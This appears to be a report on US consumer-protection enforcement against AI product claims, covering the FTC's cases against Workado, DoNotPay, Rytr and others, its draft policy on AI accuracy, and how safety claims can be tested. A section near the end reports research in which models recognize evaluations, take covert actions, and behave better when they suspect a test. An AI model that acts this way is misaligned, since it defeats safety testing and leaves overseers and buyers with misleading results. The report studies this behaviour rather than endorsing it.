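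For teachers, the problem was false accusations. Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written. A detector that was 98% accurate on both kinds would flag 98 of those and 18 human-written ones, so about 16% of the accused students would be innocent. At the estimated rates, it would flag 53 AI-written essays and 38 human-written ones, so about 42% of the accused would be innocent. The share is higher because the detector would make about twice as many false accusations as its advertised accuracy implies and catch far fewer AI-written essays.

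Testing an AI detector on human writing is like running a scan on a clean computer, because neither should find anything. Restoro's scan failed that test, but Workado's detector was right about human writing about 96% of the time. An investigator who submitted only human writing might have concluded that the advertisement was nearly true. The detector failed mostly on AI-generated text, so revealing the problem required testing it on everyday text from both people and AI. The students had already done that and published the results.

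The FTC alleged that the 98% claim was false or misleading, or was not substantiated when Workado made it. Lack of substantiation was probably the easiest to prove, because Workado's only evidence came from research abstracts and its customers were submitting marketing copy. The agency could win on that point without deciding whether 74.5% or 53.2% described the product more fairly.

The final order of August 2025 bars Workado from advertising how well its detectors work without competent and reliable evidence. Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, points out that the company paid nothing. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), Workado must also post a description of its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. This duty may be more useful to buyers, who could have seen the problem at once if they had read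 that the evidence came from research abstracts.

Workado needs suitable, timely evidence each time it repeats a claim. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities* takes this to mean that the company must keep retesting as new AI models appear. The passage of the order that CyberScoop quotes sets no testing schedule, but the reading is sensible because a detector that recognizes one model's style may not recognize the next model's.

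### One severe error in 100,000

Texas brought a similar case under its own consumer protection law. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarizes hospital patients' conditions and treatment for their doctors. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or less than 1 per 100,000. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement generated by an AI. The company settled with the state's attorney general in September 2024, when at least four large Texas hospitals were using its products.

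The attorney general called the company's metrics "likely inaccurate", according to Healthcare Dive, a trade publication. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figures. It argued that the industry had no standard for classifying such errors and that Pieces had spent several years developing its own.

A severe error rate below 1 in 100,000 is very hard to measure. If exactly 1 summary in 100,000 contained a severe error, a company could check 300,000 summaries and still have about a 5% chance of finding none. It would need to check roughly 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error before it could say with 95% confidence that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. A physician spending five minutes on each summary would need 25,000 hours to check them all.

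Pieces selected summaries at random and used a second AI to compare them with the medical records. A physician reviewed only the summaries that the second AI flagged. This is a reasonable way to find errors, but it can undercount them. If the second AI missed nine out of ten severe hallucinations, the count would be a tenth of the true number, unless physicians also checked a sample of the summaries it had passed. The count also depends on how the company defines "severe".

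The settlement addresses these problems of definition and method. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), Pieces must either explain what any advertised metric means and how it calculated the number, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. The terms last five years, though Pieces may ask to end them after one. Texas did not have to establish the true error rate to settle, and hospitals still don't have an agreed one.

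### Claims that nobody had properly tested

DoNotPay, one of the companies in Operation AI Comply, advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not employed lawyers to check the quality of its legal documents. DoNotPay could have tested this fairly by asking experienced lawyers to grade documents without knowing whether a lawyer or the software had drafted them. Without such evidence, it had no basis for the comparison, even if some customers were happy with their letters.

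In December 2024, the FTC brought a case against IntelliVision over claims that its face recognition software had no gender or racial bias and could not be fooled by a photograph or video of someone else's face, which is known as spoofing. The FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for either claim. To support the claim about bias, IntelliVision would have needed to measure error rates separately for people of different sexes and races, and even a large test could show only that any difference was small. To support the claim about spoofing, it would have needed to test the software against many kinds of fakes, including convincing ones.

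IntelliVision also said it had trained the software on millions of faces. According to the FTC, the company had used pictures of about 100,000 people and then generated altered copies of those pictures. This claim was easier to check than the one about bias, because the company's records would show how many people were in the pictures.

Evolv sold scanners to schools and other venues as a way to find weapons without stopping people for harmless belongings. The FTC alleged that the scanners missed weapons in schools and stopped students for ordinary items. In October 2022 a seven-inch knife got past one of them, and a student was stabbed with it.

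A single missed knife disproves a promise to detect every weapon, but it is much weaker evidence about how well a scanner generally performs, since even a good scanner will miss some weapons. On any such scanner, a more sensitive setting finds more knives but also stops more people carrying laptops, so a useful claim would give the rates of missed weapons and false alarms at the same setting. Advertising the best detection rate from one setting and the fewest false alarms from another would describe performance that the scanner can't achieve at any single setting.

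### An AI agent sold as a replacement for staff

The FTC sued Air AI in August 2025 over a product the company advertised as "conversational AI". Air AI claimed that the product could replace human customer service representatives, and sold it with business coaching and licenses to resell its services. According to the FTC, some buyers lost as much as $250,000.

It is difficult for a court to decide whether software can replace a customer service representative, because the answer depends on the calls the software receives, how often a person has to step in, and how many mistakes an employer would tolerate from a human in the same job. The FTC did charge Air AI with misrepresenting the performance of its services, but most of its allegations concern earnings and refunds. The company allegedly told buyers that they could earn back tens of thousands of dollars within days or months. It also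 allegedly promised refunds to buyers who didn't earn a set amount, typically two or three times what they had paid, but rarely honored that promise.

The FTC could win much of the Air AI case without proving anything about the AI, because bank records and customer correspondence can show whether buyers made money and got their refunds. The case is therefore a weak guide to how the agency would treat a company that sold a similar agent for a modest fee, with no promise of income, but overstated which jobs it could do.

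### Why the FTC withdrew its order against Rytr

Rytr sold more than forty AI writing tools, one of which generated detailed customer reviews from a few prompts. In its 2024 complaint, the FTC alleged that some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. Rytr agreed to a consent order that banned it from selling any service for writing reviews or testimonials. The Commission had approved the case by three votes to two, with Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissenting.

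The FTC argued that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive other people, and that offering the tool was unfair. Unlike the other companies, Rytr had not told its customers anything false, according to the complaint. The customers got the reviews they wanted.

Ferguson later became chairman. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan directed the FTC to review its orders and, where appropriate, change or withdraw any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The Commission set the Rytr order aside on December 22, 2025, the first time it had acted on that instruction, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

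The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* explains when a supplier is responsible for its customers' deception. A supplier can be liable if it gives a seller deceptive marketing material, if its product is inherently deceptive, or if it knows or has reason to know that a customer will use the product to break the law. The Commission found that the facts in the complaint against Rytr met none of these conditions. Rytr had not written marketing material for anyone. Its tool had an honest use, since a real customer might want a first draft of a review to edit. The FTC had never alleged that Rytr knew of any unlawful use, or even that a subscriber had published a review written with the tool.

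The unfairness charge failed for related reasons. Without a published review, the Commission saw no facts showing that consumers had suffered or were likely to suffer substantial injury. It also rejected the claim that the tool had little or no legitimate use. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that the theory would apply equally to the makers of pencils, printers and word processors, because someone might use those products to write a false advertisement.

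Some lawyers had doubted the case from the start. Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness* called the main charge unusual, because the FTC normally brings such a charge alongside an allegation that someone actually deceived consumers. Lekas, writing for a software trade association in 2024, said the dissenters' concerns were central to the case.

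The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, condemned the reversal. Its director of AI and privacy called the decision "a green light for scammers" in *CFA Statement on the FTC's Corporate Pardon of Rytr* (2025). The group is concerned about scale because a tool like Rytr's lets one person produce more fake reviews in an afternoon than a team could once have written by hand. The FTC had also argued in 2024 that shoppers could not tell the fake reviews from real ones.

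That concern is reasonable, but "green light" is an exaggeration. Posting fake reviews is still illegal, and Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) notes that the agency also wrote to companies to remind them of its rule against the practice. The FTC might have had a stronger case if it had traced some of the thousands of generated reviews to shopping websites and shown that Rytr had reason to know about them. Without that evidence, it was asking for a ban based on what subscribers might have done.

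The reversal also leaves the theory of supplier liability in place for clearer cases. Advertising Law Updates' *The FTC's "Active Listening" Settlements* contrasts Rytr with Cox's two suppliers, which gave Cox the false sales pitches. Support.com, Office Depot's supplier, would probably still be liable, because it is hard to think of an honest use for a malware warning triggered by ticking a box.

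The decision to withdraw the order against Rytr also does not help companies that exaggerate what their own AI can do. The Commission wrote that it would continue to pursue them and cited its January 2025 order against DoNotPay as an example. It finalized the orders against Cox and its suppliers eight months after withdrawing Rytr's.

### How little the courts have decided

Cox, Workado, DoNotPay, IntelliVision and Evolv all settled, as did Pieces in Texas. The FTC needs only "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law before it issues an administrative complaint. If the company agrees to an order, the FTC does not have to prove its allegations. The order binds that company and shows others what the agency objects to, but it does not bind judges in later cases.

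In a footnote to her Rytr dissent, Holyoak quoted her own earlier criticism of the Commission for asserting a novel theory of discrimination only in consent orders and "outside the scrutiny of courts". A company with a good defense may still settle because a trial would cost more than the order. Rytr accepted a ban on a product that the FTC later decided was lawful.

The FTC can also reverse its own decisions. Technology Law Updates' *No More Rytr's Block* reports that the agency reopened more orders in 2025 than in any earlier year, by its author's count, and argues that settled cases have become less reliable as precedents. The risk of reversal is greater for an experimental theory like the one in Rytr than for the performance cases, which rest on the much older requirement that companies substantiate their claims.

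Courts have not settled how much evidence an AI company needs to support its claims. If Workado had fought its case, it could have argued that a test on research abstracts was a reasonable guide to other writing, and the FTC would have answered with the students' own results. IntelliVision could have asked how small a difference in error rates must be for a company to call its software unbiased. Judges would have had to hear experts on both questions and choose a standard, as they did for claims about pomegranate juice.

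## When is a promise of accuracy specific enough to be deceptive?

Workado advertised a specific accuracy figure, so its promise was clear. A pop-up warning that a computer has three viruses is also specific, and a technician can check it. Most AI advertising is vaguer. It is harder to think of a test that could disprove xAI's description of its chatbot Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion".

Whether a promise of accuracy can count as deceptive depends partly on whether anyone could prove it wrong and on what reasonable buyers understand it to mean. Sayyed notes that under its 1983 policy statement, the FTC generally does not pursue subjective claims or correctly stated opinions, because they are neither true nor false. The table ranks five real claims from the vaguest to the most exact.

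| Claim | What would show that it is false | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "Meet your thinking partner" | Nothing that anyone could measure | Puffery |
| "Truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers" (xAI, for Grok) | A company instruction to hide or alter answers it believed were true | Mostly puffery, though "unfiltered" may state a fact |
| "Safe, accurate, and secure" (Anthropic, for Claude) | Poor results, once someone has settled how accurate and at which tasks | Arguable |
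| "The world's first robot lawyer" (DoNotPay) | A blind comparison with documents drafted by lawyers | A factual claim that needs evidence |
| "98% accurate" (Workado) | A test on the kind of text that customers submit | A factual claim that needs evidence |

"Truth-seeking" describes an aim, so a chatbot can fit the description and still get many answers wrong. But if a company used the slogan while secretly instructing its chatbot to deny something the company knew to be true, a judge could recognize the slogan as false. "Unfiltered" is easier to test because it depends on whether the company installed a filter.

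Anthropic advertised that it had trained Claude to have those three qualities. This could be a process claim, a claim about what a company did, which would be true if Anthropic had trained Claude for accuracy, however well the training worked. Many readers would probably also take it as an outcome claim, a claim about how the product will behave. If reasonable buyers drew both meanings from the advertisement, Anthropic would need support for both.

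The surrounding advertisement can also make a vague phrase more specific. For example, "thinking partner" promises very little on its own, but above a chart of medical exam scores, it might suggest that people can rely on the chatbot for medical advice.

### The promise the FTC found in AI marketing

The FTC proposed a much broader reading of AI marketing on July 1, 2026, in its draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). President Trump had ordered the agency to prepare it, mainly because of concerns about state AI laws. The commissioners voted 2–0 to seek public comments by July 31, which the FTC (2026) said would help it write a "final policy". The Federal Register still listed it as a proposal at the end of August, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version since. Even a final version would not bind the courts.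 A policy statement is normally an agency's least binding guidance, according to the law firm BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026).

The FTC argues that AI companies have told the public, explicitly or by suggestion, that their products "aim to produce the best output possible" within the limits of their technology and resources. It finds this promise in the marketing of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. People then trust the systems with questions about their health, money and relationships. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the agency also cites a figure that more than 90% of users do no further fact-checking. If a company secretly trains its system to put another goal ahead of accuracy without changing its advertising, the product no longer matches the promise, and the FTC considers this deceptive whatever the company's motive.

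One of the FTC's examples is a developer that trains a model to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices" in the facts. Suppose a user asks such a model who invented a machine, and it names the wrong person because the developer thinks the real inventor has had enough credit. The user wanted a fact and can't tell from the answer that it reflects the developer's preference instead.

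A company may put other goals ahead of accuracy if it tells its users clearly. The notice must make clear that the system is not designed to give the most accurate answer, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026). A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough. The further the system departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be.

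An app that writes bedtime stories would need to give little or no notice under this standard, because nobody expects the stories to be true. A medical chatbot that played down treatments its owner did not sell would need a warning that patients could hardly miss. Few companies would want to display such a warning, so in practice the standard might stop them from steering patients this way.

### Mistakes and deliberate steering

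Hallucinations result from technical and resource limits rather than design decisions, and the FTC does not think they raise Section 5 concerns by themselves, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026). This is consistent with the promise the FTC describes, since a company that promised only to aim for the best answer has not broken its promise if its system aims for that answer and gets it wrong.

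A company can still deceive buyers about how often its system makes mistakes. Suppose it advertises one hallucination in 10,000 answers and the true rate is one in 50. Even if technical limits cause every hallucination, the advertised rate is false. Based on the advertisement, an office that uses 200 answers a week would expect about one error a year, but it would get about four a week. It would probably check the answers much less carefully than it should. Texas objected to a claim of this kind in its case against Pieces, and the FTC could do the same under ordinary deception law.

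It is hard to tell from a chatbot's wrong answer whether the error was accidental or the company steered the chatbot toward it. The FTC could expose Restoro's scan from the outside because its investigators knew their computer was healthy. With a chatbot, they might know that an answer was wrong but not whether bad training data, chance or an instruction from the company caused it.

Researchers could look for a pattern in a chatbot's errors. Suppose it makes 100 errors on political questions, and 80 of them favor the same party. If each error were independent and equally likely to favor either side, the chance of at least 80 favoring that party would be less than one in a billion. That would all but rule out chance, but the tilt might still come from the model's training text, without anyone at the company having chosen it. The FTC would need instructions, training guidelines or emails to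 show that someone had. In the Restoro case, similar internal documents supported a test that was already persuasive, but in a case about deliberate political bias they would probably be the main evidence.

The FTC has offered little evidence that companies do this. According to Sayyed, its main factual support is one Fox News report about remarks by an Anthropic employee. He argues that the FTC, which requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for their claims, should meet a comparable standard itself. Before finalizing the policy, it could use its power to demand information from companies to find out whether the steering occurs.

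### Do different slogans make the same promise?

Sayyed accepts that ordinary deception law applies when a company makes an express, falsifiable claim without evidence, for example that its AI replaces a lawyer or detects weapons. He objects to the FTC inferring promises from slogans. He regards "Like an expert in your pocket" and "truth-seeking AI companion" as puffery, and argues that the FTC would turn them into binding warranties. He would require evidence of how consumers understood each claim by each company.

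The 90% figure does not provide that evidence. People who don't check answers are evidently relying on them. A group of State Attorneys General (2026) also agreed with the FTC that consumers rely on AI companies' public statements, and cited a Pew survey in which one in three Americans under 50 reported using chatbots daily. But people can rely on a chatbot without believing that accuracy is its only goal. For example, someone who never checks its answers may still expect it to refuse to explain how to make a bomb.

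The FTC partly concedes this point in the draft, acknowledging that AI systems probably pursue several objectives at once and that this will often match what consumers reasonably expect. A useful survey would therefore have to ask which hidden objectives would surprise people. They might accept a chatbot that softens bad news but object to one that favors products from its owner's advertisers.

The companies also promise different things. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), contrast xAI's offer of "unfiltered answers" with Anthropic's offer of a chatbot that is "safe" as well as accurate. Customers can see that the two developers have different priorities. This is a strong objection to treating the whole industry as having made a single promise, but it would not protect a company that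 broke its own. If xAI advertised unfiltered answers and secretly filtered them, the FTC would not need to consider Anthropic's advertising.

A company could also have difficulty withdrawing an industry-wide promise. As the three groups point out, the usual remedy for a false claim is to stop making it. Under the FTC's theory, a company might drop all its slogans and still be held to expectations created by its competitors' advertising. It would then have to redesign its product or display a disclaimer.

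Another dispute concerns what "accurate" means. Developers first train a language model to predict text, which leaves it poor at many practical tasks. They then adjust it in post-training, partly by collecting people's judgments about which answers are better. The three groups argue that every useful model reflects such choices, and that the FTC therefore has no neutral version to compare with a steered one. Lawyers at ZwillGen similarly object in *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) that the FTC misunderstands how companies build AI systems and what accuracy means for those systems.

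That argument works better for a chatbot as a whole than for a particular answer. Many questions have a right answer, and an incorrect election date is wrong however the developer trained the model. Sayyed therefore accepts accuracy as a standard for factual questions, but not for marriage advice or a persuasive essay, where many answers may be good. He would limit the FTC's theory to things someone can verify, such as whether a system consulted the sources the company had identified. If a company says its legal research tool uses only published court decisions, an answer taken from an internet forum breaks that promise even if the answer is correct.

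Some commenters criticize the draft but share the FTC's underlying concern. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, considers the draft incomplete, but argues in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that the integrity of AI systems is now a consumer protection issue, because people use them for financial and legal guidance and to support medical decisions. This reliance is a good reason to want some rule against hidden steering, but it doesn't show that every AI company has already promised not to steer.

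In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), the privacy group EPIC disputes the FTC's suggestion that a company might deceive users by altering outputs to comply with a state law against discrimination. EPIC argues that complying with such laws is not deceptive, and that failing to comply is more likely to be. A loan applicant presumably expects the lender's software to obey the law and would not feel deceived to learn that it did.

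### Does the First Amendment protect the marketing?

The First Amendment generally prevents the government from punishing speech for the views it expresses. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media platforms engage in protected expression when they choose which posts to display and how. ICLE argues that AI companies make similar editorial choices when they select training material and set policies for their models' answers. The Court did not decide that question, and Sayyed considers it open.

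Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation compare the draft with a hypothetical newspaper policy that few people would accept as consumer protection. The government would announce that newspapers have promised to aim for the truth, and that any newspaper with an undisclosed ideological slant must change its coverage or carry a prominent disclaimer.

The FTC's examples strengthen this objection. They include "equity" and "left-wing ideology", while a footnote exempts some refusals and limits imposed for cybersecurity. Sayyed notes that an undisclosed safety refusal also steers users away from what they asked for. If the FTC treats ideological steering and safety refusals differently, it needs evidence that consumers expect one and not the other. The three groups add that a future Commission could use the same theory against a chatbot's answers about climate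 science or vaccines. In *Public Comment re*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) share the FTC's concern about state laws. However, they warn that replacing many regulators with one does not help if the rules still burden expression.

The disclaimer also may not count as the "purely factual and uncontroversial information" that the government can generally require businesses to disclose. A company could publish its chatbot's standing instructions, known as a system prompt, without endorsing anyone's opinion of them. But a disclaimer saying the company had put ideology ahead of accuracy could force it to state something it sincerely denies.

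These objections do not extend to false advertising. TechFreedom (2026) argues that the FTC has failed to reconcile its draft with the First Amendment, but acknowledges that the agency has long policed commercial speech, which receives less protection. ICLE considers chatbot answers protected, but agrees that the FTC can act against false or misleading factual claims in AI marketing. It contrasts such claims with the case of a man named Alvarez, who lied at a public meeting about having received the Medal of Honor. In his case, the Supreme Court rejected a general First Amendment exception for false statements, but still recognized that the government may punish fraud. A company that invented a test result to sell software could not expect the protection that Alvarez received.

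The FTC can challenge an advertisement for a newspaper without deciding what the newspaper should print. For example, if a publisher advertised that two editors checked every story when nobody checked any, the agency could prove the deception from staff records without judging the articles.

AI cases are less straightforward because the FTC may have to examine a product's outputs to test a claim about them. Checking whether Workado's detector was 98% accurate meant running it on samples and counting the errors, but Workado had chosen both the measure and the score. If a company promises only a "thinking partner", the FTC has to choose the measure itself, perhaps by deciding what the best answer to a political question would have been. The First Amendment objection is weak against a case about an advertised percentage, but much stronger when the government has to define the right answer.

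### "Accurate", "reliable" and "safe" without a number

A claim without a number can still be specific enough to deceive. In the FTC's case against ECM BioFilms, which sold an additive said to make plastic "biodegradable", the Commission found that buyers took the word, with no time stated, to mean that the plastic would break down within five years. In 2017 a federal appeals court accepted consumer surveys as valid evidence of that implied claim. Sayyed cites the decision as an example of the proper method.

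The FTC could use the same method against the mushroom app. Suppose the company deletes "95%" and calls the app "accurate" instead. Researchers show that advertisement to 300 people, show another 300 the same advertisement without the word, and ask both groups how often the app is right. If 40% of people who saw the word answer "at least nine times in ten", compared with 15% of those who didn't, the word conveyed that level of accuracy to about 25% of viewers, which is probably a significant minority. If the app is right only six times in ten, the company has probably deceived those viewers, even though it stated no figure.

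A survey about a general chatbot would be less useful because people use it for many purposes. One person might take "accurate" to mean good at arithmetic, while another might think of recent news. The FTC would have a better case against an advertisement that promised "accurate answers to your tax questions", since tax experts could write test questions and mark the answers.

"Reliable" suggests that a product will keep working, which can require different evidence from "accurate". Suppose an AI agent performs each step of a task correctly 90% of the time. If errors on different steps are independent, it will finish ten steps without a mistake only about 35% of the time. Its maker might be able to defend "accurate" for single steps, but a business that relied on the word "reliable" and gave the agent ten-step jobs would find at least one mistake in most of them.

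A company takes a considerable risk if it calls a medical chatbot "safe" without testing its advice, because bad advice could seriously harm patients. "Safe" is vaguer for a general chatbot, where it might mean that the chatbot withholds dangerous instructions, protects private data or avoids harming vulnerable users. A company can make the claim clearer by naming the danger it tested for.

The law gives companies a reason to be vague, since an exact figure is easier to disprove. This is bad for buyers, because an honest "75% on everyday text" is more useful to them than "highly accurate". The three groups suggest that benchmarks could support the claims developers already choose to make, though they acknowledge that many benchmarks have serious flaws. If Workado had advertised its detector as "highly accurate", the students' results would still have shown how often it failed, but the FTC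 would probably have needed a survey to establish what customers thought the company had promised.

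## Can a claim that an AI model is safe be proved or disproved?

A survey can show what buyers think "safe" means, but not whether the product is safe in that sense. Suppose the mushroom company says "We tested our app on 200 poisonous species before release" and "Our app is safe". The first is a process claim, about what the company did, and the second is an outcome claim, about how the app will behave. An investigator with the company's files could probably settle the first in an afternoon. Settling the second might take years, and experts could still disagree.

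### What test records can settle

An investigator would check the claim about 200 species by asking for the list of species, the photographs, the results and the dates. If the list has only 40 species, or the test took place a month after the release, the claim is false however good the app is. Similarly, the clean-computer test worked because the FTC could compare the scan's report with a fact it already knew.

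However, the mushroom company's test records are harder to check than Restoro's software, which anyone could buy and run. Buyers and journalists can't see the records unless an employee discloses them. The FTC can demand them, and a company that says it ran a test but can't produce any record of it is in a weak position, because it must already have its evidence when it makes the claim.

A true process claim can still mislead. If the app misidentified 60 of the 200 species, the company's claim to have tested it on all 200 would be true, but most buyers would assume that the app had passed. Words such as "thorough" and "adequate" cause a different problem, because records can show that a test lasted a week but not whether a week was enough.

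### Three statements about safety

OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" describes what the company values. Budgets and staffing might cast doubt on it, but no particular level of either would prove it false, so a court could well treat it as puffery.

OpenAI has also advertised that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) against the company quotes both statements. "By default" suggests that some protections are on without a parent doing anything, which an investigator could check by opening an account as a 15-year-old. The rest is a modest claim about outcomes. It can be true even if some teenagers come to harm, just as seat belts help keep passengers safe even though some people die wearing them. To disprove it, someone would have to show that the protections do very little, or that teenagers are worse off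 with the chatbot than without it.

Google called Gemini 2.5 its "most secure model family to date" when it introduced the models in 2025. This is also an outcome claim, but it is easier to test because it is a comparison. Testers could try the same attacks on Gemini 2.5 and its predecessors and count how many succeeded. They would have to agree on which attacks to use, but they wouldn't need to agree on how secure a model ought to be. However, the claim could be true even if Gemini 2.5 were still easy to attack.

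### What would count as evidence of safety?

Under the Pfizer factors, the evidence a seller needs depends partly on what experts in the field consider reasonable. For pomegranate juice, the experts were specialists in heart disease and prostate cancer. No single field covers a general chatbot. Psychiatrists can judge how it answers a suicidal teenager, toxicologists can judge its advice on mixing drugs, and security researchers can judge whether an AI agent will break into other people's computers. None of them can judge whether the product is safe overall, so a company that calls it "safe" without qualification may need evidence from all of them.

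FTC orders often require "competent and reliable scientific evidence", meaning roughly that qualified people have run objective tests using methods their profession accepts. Few methods for testing chatbots are accepted in this way, and different methods can give completely different answers about whether a model is safe.

Bean and colleagues demonstrated this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomized study with about 1,300 participants. Given written medical scenarios, the AI models working alone named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. When members of the public used the same models on the same scenarios, they named one less than 35% of the time, no better than a control group who used their usual sources. Participants using the models left out important details or missed the right suggestion in the answer. A company that had tested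 only the model could sincerely report the 95% figure even though the product did not help its customers.

Experts sometimes disagree about which test is right. In 2014 the US government accused the drug company Bayer of breaking an earlier order by selling a probiotic without adequate evidence. The government's expert said that Bayer needed randomized trials in people, while Bayer's experts considered its existing studies sufficient. A federal judge in New Jersey ruled for Bayer in 2015, partly because nobody had told the company beforehand that it needed such trials. The government had to meet a higher standard of proof than usual because it was asking the court to hold Bayer in contempt. But an AI company could also argue today that nobody told it which tests it needed, since no agency has announced which tests a claim of safety requires.

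The disagreement matters less if the company has done hardly any testing. If a company calls its chatbot safe for teenagers but has never tested it on the kinds of conversations teenagers have, any expert would agree that the claim lacks a reasonable basis. The FTC could win that case without defining "safe", so it is often easier to show that a safety claim is unsupported than to show that it is false.

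A company that has done some testing can also make a narrower claim. For example, it could say that its chatbot referred the user to a crisis line in 480 of 500 conversations with psychiatrists posing as suicidal teenagers. Readers could decide whether 96% was good enough, and the FTC could check the figure against the transcripts.

### What a thousand successful tests prove

Suppose a company runs 1,000 tests of its chatbot and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.3%, the chance of 1,000 independent tests all succeeding would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. (Statisticians call the shortcut the "rule of three": divide three by the number of tests.)

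If people use the chatbot 100 million times a day, a rate of 0.3% allows up to 300,000 failures a day. The table gives the same calculation for larger tests.

| Tests, with no failures | Failure rate is probably below | Failures still possible per day, at 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 |
| 10 million | 0.00003% | 30 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

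These are upper limits. The true rate may be far lower or even zero, and the company can't tell which from the tests. Three hundred million tests are possible only if another AI grades the answers, and then the grader's mistakes limit what anyone can conclude.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the company wrote 50 scenarios and reworded each 20 times, it would have 1,000 tests, but a chatbot that handles one version well will probably handle the other 19 well too. In the worst case, the company has effectively run only 50 tests, and the limit rises from 0.3% to about 6%.

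Even independent tests are informative only if they resemble real use. If one conversation in 100 involved someone in a crisis, and a chatbot gave dangerous advice in 5% of those, 100 million conversations a day would include 50,000 dangerous answers. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would include only about ten crises and have a 61% chance of containing no dangerous answers. If the company tested 1,000 crisis conversations instead, it would expect to find about 50. A sensible company therefore concentrates its tests where it expects trouble, but it can do this only for dangers it has thought of.

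### Products that recognize a test

Tests may also mislead if the model can tell it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored the answers by how often a model rated a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92.

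An AI model can behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model to stop taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from its user. After the training, the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and the researchers showed that this awareness itself reduced covert behavior. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

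In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that a situation looked like a test, and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. When researchers suppressed the model's internal patterns associated with recognizing a test, it misbehaved more in some cases.

These models are more than a year old, and the experiments do not show how large the gap is for any product now on sale. To see why the gap matters, suppose a chatbot recognizes nine out of ten tests and never fails those, but fails 2% of the time otherwise. Its test results would show a failure rate of 0.2%, a tenth of the rate its users experience. More tests of the same kind would make the company more confident in the 0.2% figure without correcting it.

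The FTC has already dealt with a product that could detect when it was being tested. In March 2016 it sued Volkswagen over seven years of advertising for "clean diesel" cars. The company had sold or leased more than 550,000 of them in the United States. Software in the cars monitored signs such as speed and steering wheel position to detect official emissions tests. The full emissions controls operated during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

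Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the difference in 2014 by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted using the software, so the FTC had little left to prove when it sued, and the company settled within months.

The comparison with AI holds in one important respect. In both cases, the product behaved differently when someone was measuring it, so a good result was weak evidence of how it would behave in ordinary use. A buyer who relied on the result would be misled in the same way, and the FTC can stop a deceptive claim without proving intent.

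The comparison with Volkswagen is weaker on what the companies did. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to defeat the test, while AI developers have mostly found that their models learned to recognize tests without anyone intending it. That difference would matter to a jury deciding on fraud, but it becomes less important once a company discovers the problem. If the company knows that its model often recognizes safety tests and still advertises the scores without disclosing this, it is leaving out a fact that could change what the scores mean, much as POM left out its unfavorable trials.

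Although "clean" is a vague word, Volkswagen's claim could also be checked against a legal limit on nitrogen oxide emissions, because road tests measured how much the cars emitted. There is no such limit for dangerous answers from a chatbot. An equivalent of the road test would also be harder to run for a chatbot. Anyone could rent a Volkswagen and drive it, but the best evidence of how a chatbot behaves in real use is in its users' private conversations, which the company holds.

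### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida has made the fullest attempt so far to treat safety marketing as deception. On June 1, 2026, its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County. Florida was the first state to sue the company, according to The Daily Record's *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI over child safety risks* (2026). The lawsuit relies on Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, which defines deception almost exactly as the FTC does and requires courts to give great weight to how the FTC and federal courts interpret Section 5. A ruling would show how a court applies the same test to a chatbot, though it would not bind the FTC.

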